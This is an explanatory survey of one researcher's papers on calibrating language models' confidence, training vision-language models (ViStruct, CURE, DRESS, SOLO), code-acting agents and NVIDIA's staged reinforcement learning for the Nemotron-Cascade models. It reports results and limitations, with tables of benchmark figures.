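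| Method | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.00 | 97.03 | 82.05 | 4.86 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.00 | 92.26 | 73.20 | 1.39 |
| Second T5 as judge | 91.00 | 76.98 | 3.40 | 20.65 |
| Same T5, trained on both tasks together | 91.87 | 77.62 | 5.09 | 20.15 |

The judges were very good at finding mistakes. Confidence in wrong answers fell from 82% to under 6%, far more than confidence in right answers did. But ECE became much worse because confidence was now too low overall. A likely reason is that the team balanced the training data so that half of the answers were wrong, while only about 9% of the classifier's answers to new food reviews were wrong. If so, rescaling the judges' confidence afterwards might fix much of the problem. As they stand, the learnable methods are suitable for picking out answers for a person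 to check, but not for uses that need accurate percentages.

They also helped on some unfamiliar data. On a set of sentence pairs designed to fool models, the ordinary T5 was right 31% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among three options, but its average confidence was 86%. When the second T5 estimated confidence instead, the average fell to 42%.

The separate judge did about as well as the model that judged itself. This affects how to interpret earlier experiments in which researchers trained GPT-3 to state its uncertainty in words. Chen and colleagues argue that such training succeeds largely because the task is learnable, since an outside model with the same training data can do it too. The earlier results therefore may not show that a model can look inward and report what it knows.

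### Models that express doubt

All of this assumed a large supply of held-out examples, which many users don't have. Chen addressed that problem in a 2023 paper with Ji and Xingyao Wang, another student at Illinois. Their method, LM-TOAST, needs only one training set. It trains a model on part of the data, grades that model's answers on the rest, and uses the grades to teach the final model to judge its own answers while it learns the original task.

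R-Tuning applies a similar idea to large language models that answer questions in full sentences. Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin led the work jointly, and Chen was the seventh of nine authors. The team first asks the model the questions in its training set and sorts them by whether it answers correctly. They then add a statement of certainty or uncertainty to each training answer, so that the model learns to express uncertainty about the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NAACL 2024, a major language-processing conference. The labels may go out of date if developers later train the model further, because they are based on its answers at the time of sorting.

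SaySelf trains a language model to give a confidence level and explain its uncertainty. Tianyang Xu and Shujin Wu led the project, with Chen and Jing Gao as corresponding authors. The team samples several answers to each question, and another language model summarises the disagreements in their reasoning as a short explanation for use in training. Reinforcement learning then rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises it in wrong ones.

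### Calibration in larger models

Later research suggests that the problem arises after pre-training. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that RoBERTa is well calibrated at its original task of filling in missing words, and that ordinary fine-tuning damages the features that this calibration depends on. This is consistent with the 2022 results. Chen and colleagues showed that adapting a model to a task doesn't teach it calibration, but their experiments provide little evidence about whether it was calibrated beforehand.

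*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of when large language models should be calibrated about the meaning of their answers, treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. The standard pre-training objective penalises a model for putting too much or too little probability on the next word. The theory predicts that this will also calibrate the model on whole answers if it can already estimate how likely it is to give each one. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so there is no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after it. Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration, because the model may not be able to predict its answer before reasoning.

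The theory also covers fine-tuning on worked examples with the standard objective. This seems to conflict with the 2022 study, where such training produced overconfidence, but the two may be compatible. The prediction depends on the model performing close to its best possible level on the kind of data in question, and a classifier trained repeatedly on a small dataset can fit those examples closely while becoming too confident on new ones.

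The warning about overconfidence therefore still applies, especially to models whose developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The 2022 finding about size is harder to generalize, because the largest model tested had 3 billion parameters and the effect appeared on tasks where accuracy had already levelled off. It gives no reason to expect larger models to be worse calibrated on tasks where their accuracy is still improving.

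## Training vision-language models and coding agents

From 2023 Chen spent less time testing other people's models and more time training new ones. The general-purpose models mentioned in Chen's Underline biography were meant to handle new tasks from few or no examples. The "scalable approaches" on the mid-2024 homepage are methods that keep improving as developers add data and computing power. Most of the models Chen helped train at UIUC and SRI work with images, while the later work at NVIDIA is about reasoning and software agents.

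### Image structure as code

A vision-language model may recognise a horse and some grass in a photograph without working out that the horse is eating the grass. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ViStruct*, tried to correct this by training a model on descriptions of images written in Python, a programming language. A simplified description of the photograph, with invented positions, might look like this:

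```
h = horse(loc=[12, 40, 310, 280], attributes=[brown, hungry])
g = grass(loc=[0, 200, 480, 360])
walk_on(sub=h, obj=g)
eat(eater=h, food=g)
```

In this format, the description must state which object does what to which other object. The team took its definitions of objects and events from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and FrameNet, a database of event types.

During training, the team hid part of the code and the model had to fill it in from the image. The model first learned to name the main objects, then to locate them, give their attributes, identify relations between them and finally describe events. At each stage, the team mixed in a small random sample from the earlier stages so that the model would not forget them. For the events, a language program produced the training labels by identifying who did what in each image's caption.

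*If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand*, a 2024 survey, describes ViStruct as an extension of Code4Struct to images. Code4Struct used code to extract the participants in events from text.

In one test, the model had to name the relation between two given objects. ViStruct averaged 72.17% across four measures in 2023. The same base model averaged 69.81% when the team trained it on the same data in ordinary language instead of code, and 70.10% when they mixed all five levels together instead of training on them in order. Both the code and the ordering seem to help a little.

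ViStruct beat earlier systems only on rare relations, though Chen and colleagues say it did so consistently. One specialised system, Motif+D, found slightly more of the correct relations in its top 50 guesses (76.28% against ViStruct's 75.71%). ViStruct was ahead when each type of relation counted equally, however common it was (63.71% against 60.20%). The results were similar in a harder test where the models also had to identify the objects.

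The advantage of code was largest when the models had no training on the test task. In that setting, ViStruct found 18.22% of the relations, while the ordinary-language version found 7.05%. Some of that gap probably comes from the test using the same format for relations as ViStruct's training. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that the base model was too weak to write whole descriptions in code for new tasks.

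### Reasoning steps at SRI

Chen wrote both papers from the SRI internship with Ji and the three SRI hosts. The first, *Measuring and Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Sikka et al., 2023), combines a benchmark with a training experiment. The benchmark, CURE, tests whether a model that draws the right conclusion from a picture also gets the steps leading to it right.

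In one example, the model has to conclude from a photograph that a girl is turning two. It also has to answer smaller questions, such as what is on the cake and what each candle represents. Every question has six options. The team defined consistency in two directions:

forward consistency = (problems with all steps and the conclusion right) / (problems with all steps right)

backward consistency = (problems with all steps and the conclusion right) / (problems with the conclusion right)

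Suppose a model gets the conclusion right on 80 problems out of 100, all the steps right on 70, and both right on 60. Its forward consistency is 60/70, or 86%, and its backward consistency is 60/80, or 75%.

The team started with 10,000 examples from Sherlock, a dataset of images paired with conclusions people drew from them. GPT-4 wrote the smaller questions and the wrong options. The researchers then inspected samples for common faults, such as a "wrong" option that was also correct, and told GPT-4 to discard every problem that had one. After six rounds, human annotators reviewed the remaining problems. The final set has 1,622 problems, and annotators found faults in 3% of a sample of 200.

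These are some of the 2023 results, in per cent. CoTBLIP is the team's own system, and the human scores come from the sample of 200.

| | Conclusion right | All steps right | Both right | Forward consistency | Backward consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 54.6 | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| CoTBLIP | 80.1 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| GPT-3.5, without the image | 33.4 | 40.3 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 47.8 |

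BLIP-2, the best existing model, got at least one step wrong in almost 30% of the problems where its conclusion was right. Models often failed at the first step, which is usually a question about something plainly visible.

The GPT-3.5 result is a problem for the benchmark. Without seeing any pictures, the model answered every step correctly in 40% of problems, compared with the less than 1% expected from random guessing. The wording must reveal many of the answers, even though one of the six rounds was meant to remove such problems. The chat model LLaVA chose the right conclusion 14.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its informal training data, but LLaVA may just have been bad at multiple-choice questions.

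To build CoTBLIP, the team first trained a copy of BLIP-2 on written chains of reasoning. This model then generated three chains for each of many new images, and GPT-3.5 ranked them using the image's caption. The team labelled the best chain "good" and the other two "bad", and trained the model to generate chains that matched a given label. The finished CoTBLIP generates reasoning, which an unmodified BLIP-2 then uses to choose a conclusion.

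CoTBLIP got both the steps and the conclusion right on only about 38 more of the 1,622 problems than BLIP-2 did. Chen and colleagues also report better forward consistency, but this reflects the same gain. BLIP-2 answered the smaller questions without CoTBLIP's help, so the number of problems with all steps right stayed the same, and forward consistency rose only because more of the conclusions were right.

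CURE also supplies the reasoning steps, so it doesn't assess the reasoning that a model writes on its own. *VG-CoT* (2026) describes a remaining gap in testing whether a model's reasoning is logical and whether it uses the evidence in the image, and proposes a benchmark that scores both.

### Learning from written feedback

In the second SRI project, *DRESS*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model on written feedback from GPT-4 instead of "good" and "bad" labels. They had posted a first version of the paper in November 2023.

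GPT-4 scored each of the model's answers from 1 to 4, using detailed human captions and a list of object locations instead of the images themselves. It also wrote a critique, which summed up what was good or bad about the answer in five to seven words, and a refinement, which explained how to improve it. For instance, if the model mentions a dog that isn't in the picture, the critique might be "Relevant answer, but invents a dog", and the refinement might be "Remove the dog and describe the umbrella."

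The feedback covered helpfulness, honesty (whether the answer avoids describing things that aren't in the image) and harmlessness. The team collected it for 33,000 questions, including 3,000 meant to elicit harmful answers. If an answer scored badly, the model was given the refinement and tried again, and GPT-4 assessed the new answer too.

A written comment isn't a number that training can push up or down. The team got round this by making the comment part of the input. For each answer r, training minimises

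−log P(r | image, question, score, critique, earlier turns),

where the earlier turns include the previous answers and the refinements they received. The model sees bad answers as well as good ones, but always with a description of their quality, so it learns what distinguishes them. In use, the prompt simply asks for an "excellent" answer. Chen and colleagues call this conditional reinforcement learning, though the model is really learning to predict text, as it does in ordinary training.

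The table compares DRESS with the best of the six other models in each test. GPT-4 graded helpfulness and safety.

| Test | DRESS | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, everyday photographs | 74.70 | 72.64 (InstructBLIP) |
| Helpfulness, more varied images | 26.45 | 24.17 (miniGPT4) |
| Captions with an invented object, first prompt | 3.30% | 3.45% (InstructBLIP) |
| Captions with an invented object, second prompt | 9.84% | 3.50% (BLIP-2) |
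| Safety against harmful requests | 88.56 | 75.05 (miniGPT4) |

The effect on helpfulness is the best established, because the team also tested a version without the feedback stage. That version averaged 70.05 on the everyday photographs, and the full model averaged 74.42 in the same experiment. Removing the critiques lowered the average by almost 3 points, and removing the refinements lowered it by about 1. The answers did not become more accurate, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback doesn't improve a model's basic ability to understand images.

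DRESS had an advantage in the safety test. The test requests came from VLSafe, a dataset the team had built, and DRESS had trained on 4,764 other requests from it. The team used 1,764 of those in ordinary training before the feedback stage and did not measure safety without the feedback, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

Using GPT-4 both to give training feedback and to evaluate the results could also favour DRESS, which may have learned to give the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly. However, the team compared GPT-4's feedback scores with those of three human annotators, and they agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

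Unlike the other models, DRESS could also improve an answer over several turns when it received advice. However, the language models that gave the advice had seen a reference answer. A user who doesn't know the answer would give less helpful advice.

### SOLO

Most vision-language models of the time, including DRESS, joined three parts: an image encoder already trained to turn pictures into numbers, a language model, and a connector between them. In *A Single Transformer for Scalable Vision-Language Modeling*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that this design would be hard to scale. The encoder is usually less than a tenth the size of the language model, so it can become a bottleneck. Many encoders also accept only small square images, and developers have to work out how large to make each part.

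Their model, SOLO, is a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with no separate encoder. It starts as Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. SOLO divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels becomes 32 × 24 = 768 squares. A linear calculation turns each square into the same kind of vector the model uses for a piece of text, and special markers show where each row ends. The model then processes squares and words together.

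The design was not new. VisualBERT had used it in 2019 and the company behind Fuyu-8B had scaled it up, but without publishing how it trained the model. Chen and colleagues published a full recipe and their code. Pre-training has three stages:

1. The model learns to name the object in each of 13 million labelled images from ImageNet.
2. It trains on captions from the web, along with web pages, charts and scanned text.
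3. It trains briefly on a smaller set of cleaner data.

The team then trained the model to follow instructions, using a mixture of question-answering, captioning and text-only examples. Pre-training ran on eight A100 GPUs, which is modest hardware even for a university. At the reported speed of 20,000 tokens a second, the 23 billion tokens of pre-training would take about 13 days. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the project, according to the journal version, *SOLO* (2024). DARPA had also supported ViStruct and CURE.

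When the team skipped the first stage, the model reached the same loss on captions (the prediction error that training reduces) but wrote captions unrelated to the image. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because most words in a caption are easy to predict without the image. In "This is a dog", only "dog" depends on the picture, so a model that already writes well can lower its loss by learning the other three words. In the first stage, the model only names objects, so "dog" is the only word it has to learn. The example captions come from one randomly chosen image, but the version without the first stage also did worse on several benchmarks after further training.

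These are SOLO's results from July 2024 alongside those of two models with separate encoders. The MME score is a points total, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | SOLO | LLaVA-v1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| MME (perception and reasoning) | 1,260 | 1,808 | 1,821 |
| SEED-Bench (general) | 64.4 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 73.3 | 69.2 | 73.0 |
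| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 34.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 61.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 |

SOLO performed about as well as LLaVA-v1.5 and worse than the newer LLaVA-NeXT. LLaVA-v1.5 used a different language model, so the team also built a LLaVA-style model from Mistral-7B with SOLO's training data. This model and SOLO were about equal overall, though SOLO was better at visual mathematics and the LLaVA-style model was better at general questions. Removing the encoder therefore made little difference to overall quality at this size. The argument for SOLO was that it would improve more with scale, which can't be tested with a single 7-billion-parameter model.

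SOLO also lost some of Mistral's language ability, especially its factual knowledge. The team had mixed plain text into every training stage to prevent this, but the loss on text kept rising during the second stage, and tripling the amount of text didn't stop it. Chen and colleagues were unsure whether training on images had displaced other knowledge or the text they used was worse than Mistral's original training data.

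Later work supports the expectation that scale would help. *The Scalability of Simplicity* (2025) introduced SAIL, another single transformer, which was trained on more data and performed comparably to models with separate encoders. SAIL also lost some language ability, but less when its training included more text.

### Which words matter, and which small models predict large ones

Chen returned to the caption problem in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, a 2025 paper with Hao Peng, Tong Zhang and Ji. As the title indicates, the method gives priority during pre-training to the parts of a caption that relate to the image. SOLO's first stage had dealt with the problem less directly, by starting with labels that contain little unrelated to the image.

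Chen worked with Binxuan Huang, his host at Amazon, on another difficulty that SOLO had run into. Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to several small models, to forecast how a much larger one will turn out before they pay to train it. These formulas often forecast the loss, but SOLO's experiments had shown that two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, which Chen wrote with Huang, Ji and three others, is about forecasting performance on actual tasks. A reliable forecast of task performance would be more useful to a company deciding whether to train a model, because its customers see how well the model does tasks and not its loss.

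### Xingyao Wang and code as action

Xingyao Wang, the other joint first author of the SOLO paper, also worked with Chen on agents and is a co-author of eight papers on Chen's list. Wang is first author and Chen second on *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (ICML 2024). An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching a website or editing a file, and uses the results to decide what to do next. With executable code actions, the agent acts by writing a program, which a computer then runs. One short program can, for example, open a hundred files and rename those that contain a certain word, a task that might otherwise take a hundred separate commands.

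ViStruct had also used code, but only to describe things. The two lines of work overlapped in SOLO, whose instruction training included 71,000 text-only examples from CodeAct, the code-actions project.

Chen and Wang worked on three other papers about agents and tools. MINT tests how well models use tools and written feedback over several turns, as DRESS did with images. CRAFT, which Lifan Yuan and Chen led jointly, gives a model specialised sets of tools that it can search. SyncMind, led by Xuehang Guo, measures whether an agent can recover after falling out of sync with others working on the same software.

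Guo and Zhenhailong Wang also led *Perception-aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, a paper with Chen on reinforcement learning for reasoning about images. By then reinforcement learning was becoming central to Chen's work.

### Reinforcement learning at NVIDIA

The December 2025 report *Nemotron-Cascade* describes how Chen's team at NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to reason. The team applied reinforcement learning to one domain at a time, whereas many developers mix different kinds of problem in the same round. Mixing them is awkward because a program can check the answer to a sum almost instantly but can take much longer to check a piece of software, and some problems need much longer answers than others.

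The models first learned from worked examples, then from five stages of reinforcement learning: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming problems and software engineering. The team found that the human-preference stage also improved reasoning, partly by making answers less wordy. Training in separate stages let the team choose different settings for each domain.

A model trained on domains in sequence could forget mathematics while it learns programming. ViStruct needed samples of old data to guard against forgetting, and SOLO lost knowledge despite similar precautions. The NVIDIA team reports that later stages rarely lowered scores in earlier domains and sometimes raised them, and argues that reinforcement learning is resistant to this kind of forgetting. If that holds more widely, it's a strong practical reason to train in sequence.

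In December 2025, the 14-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek-R1-0528 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek's model has 671 billion parameters and had supplied worked examples for the smaller model's training. The NVIDIA model also reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Both tests use short, self-contained problems, so the results are weak evidence of the model's ability in the final stage, software engineering, where it has to work with existing code. NVIDIA released the models, along with separate data for that stage.

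Software engineering is also the only area where Chen's own contribution is documented. In Chen's publication list, the entry for the report on Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model for agents, includes the note "Contribute to SWE-Agents RL", meaning reinforcement learning for software-engineering agents. The author lists of the two *Cascade* reports don't show who did what.

The second of these, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), has 17 authors, with Zhuolin Yang first and Chen eighth. Six are marked as equal contributors, but this time Chen is not one of them. The report combines training in one domain after another with on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them.
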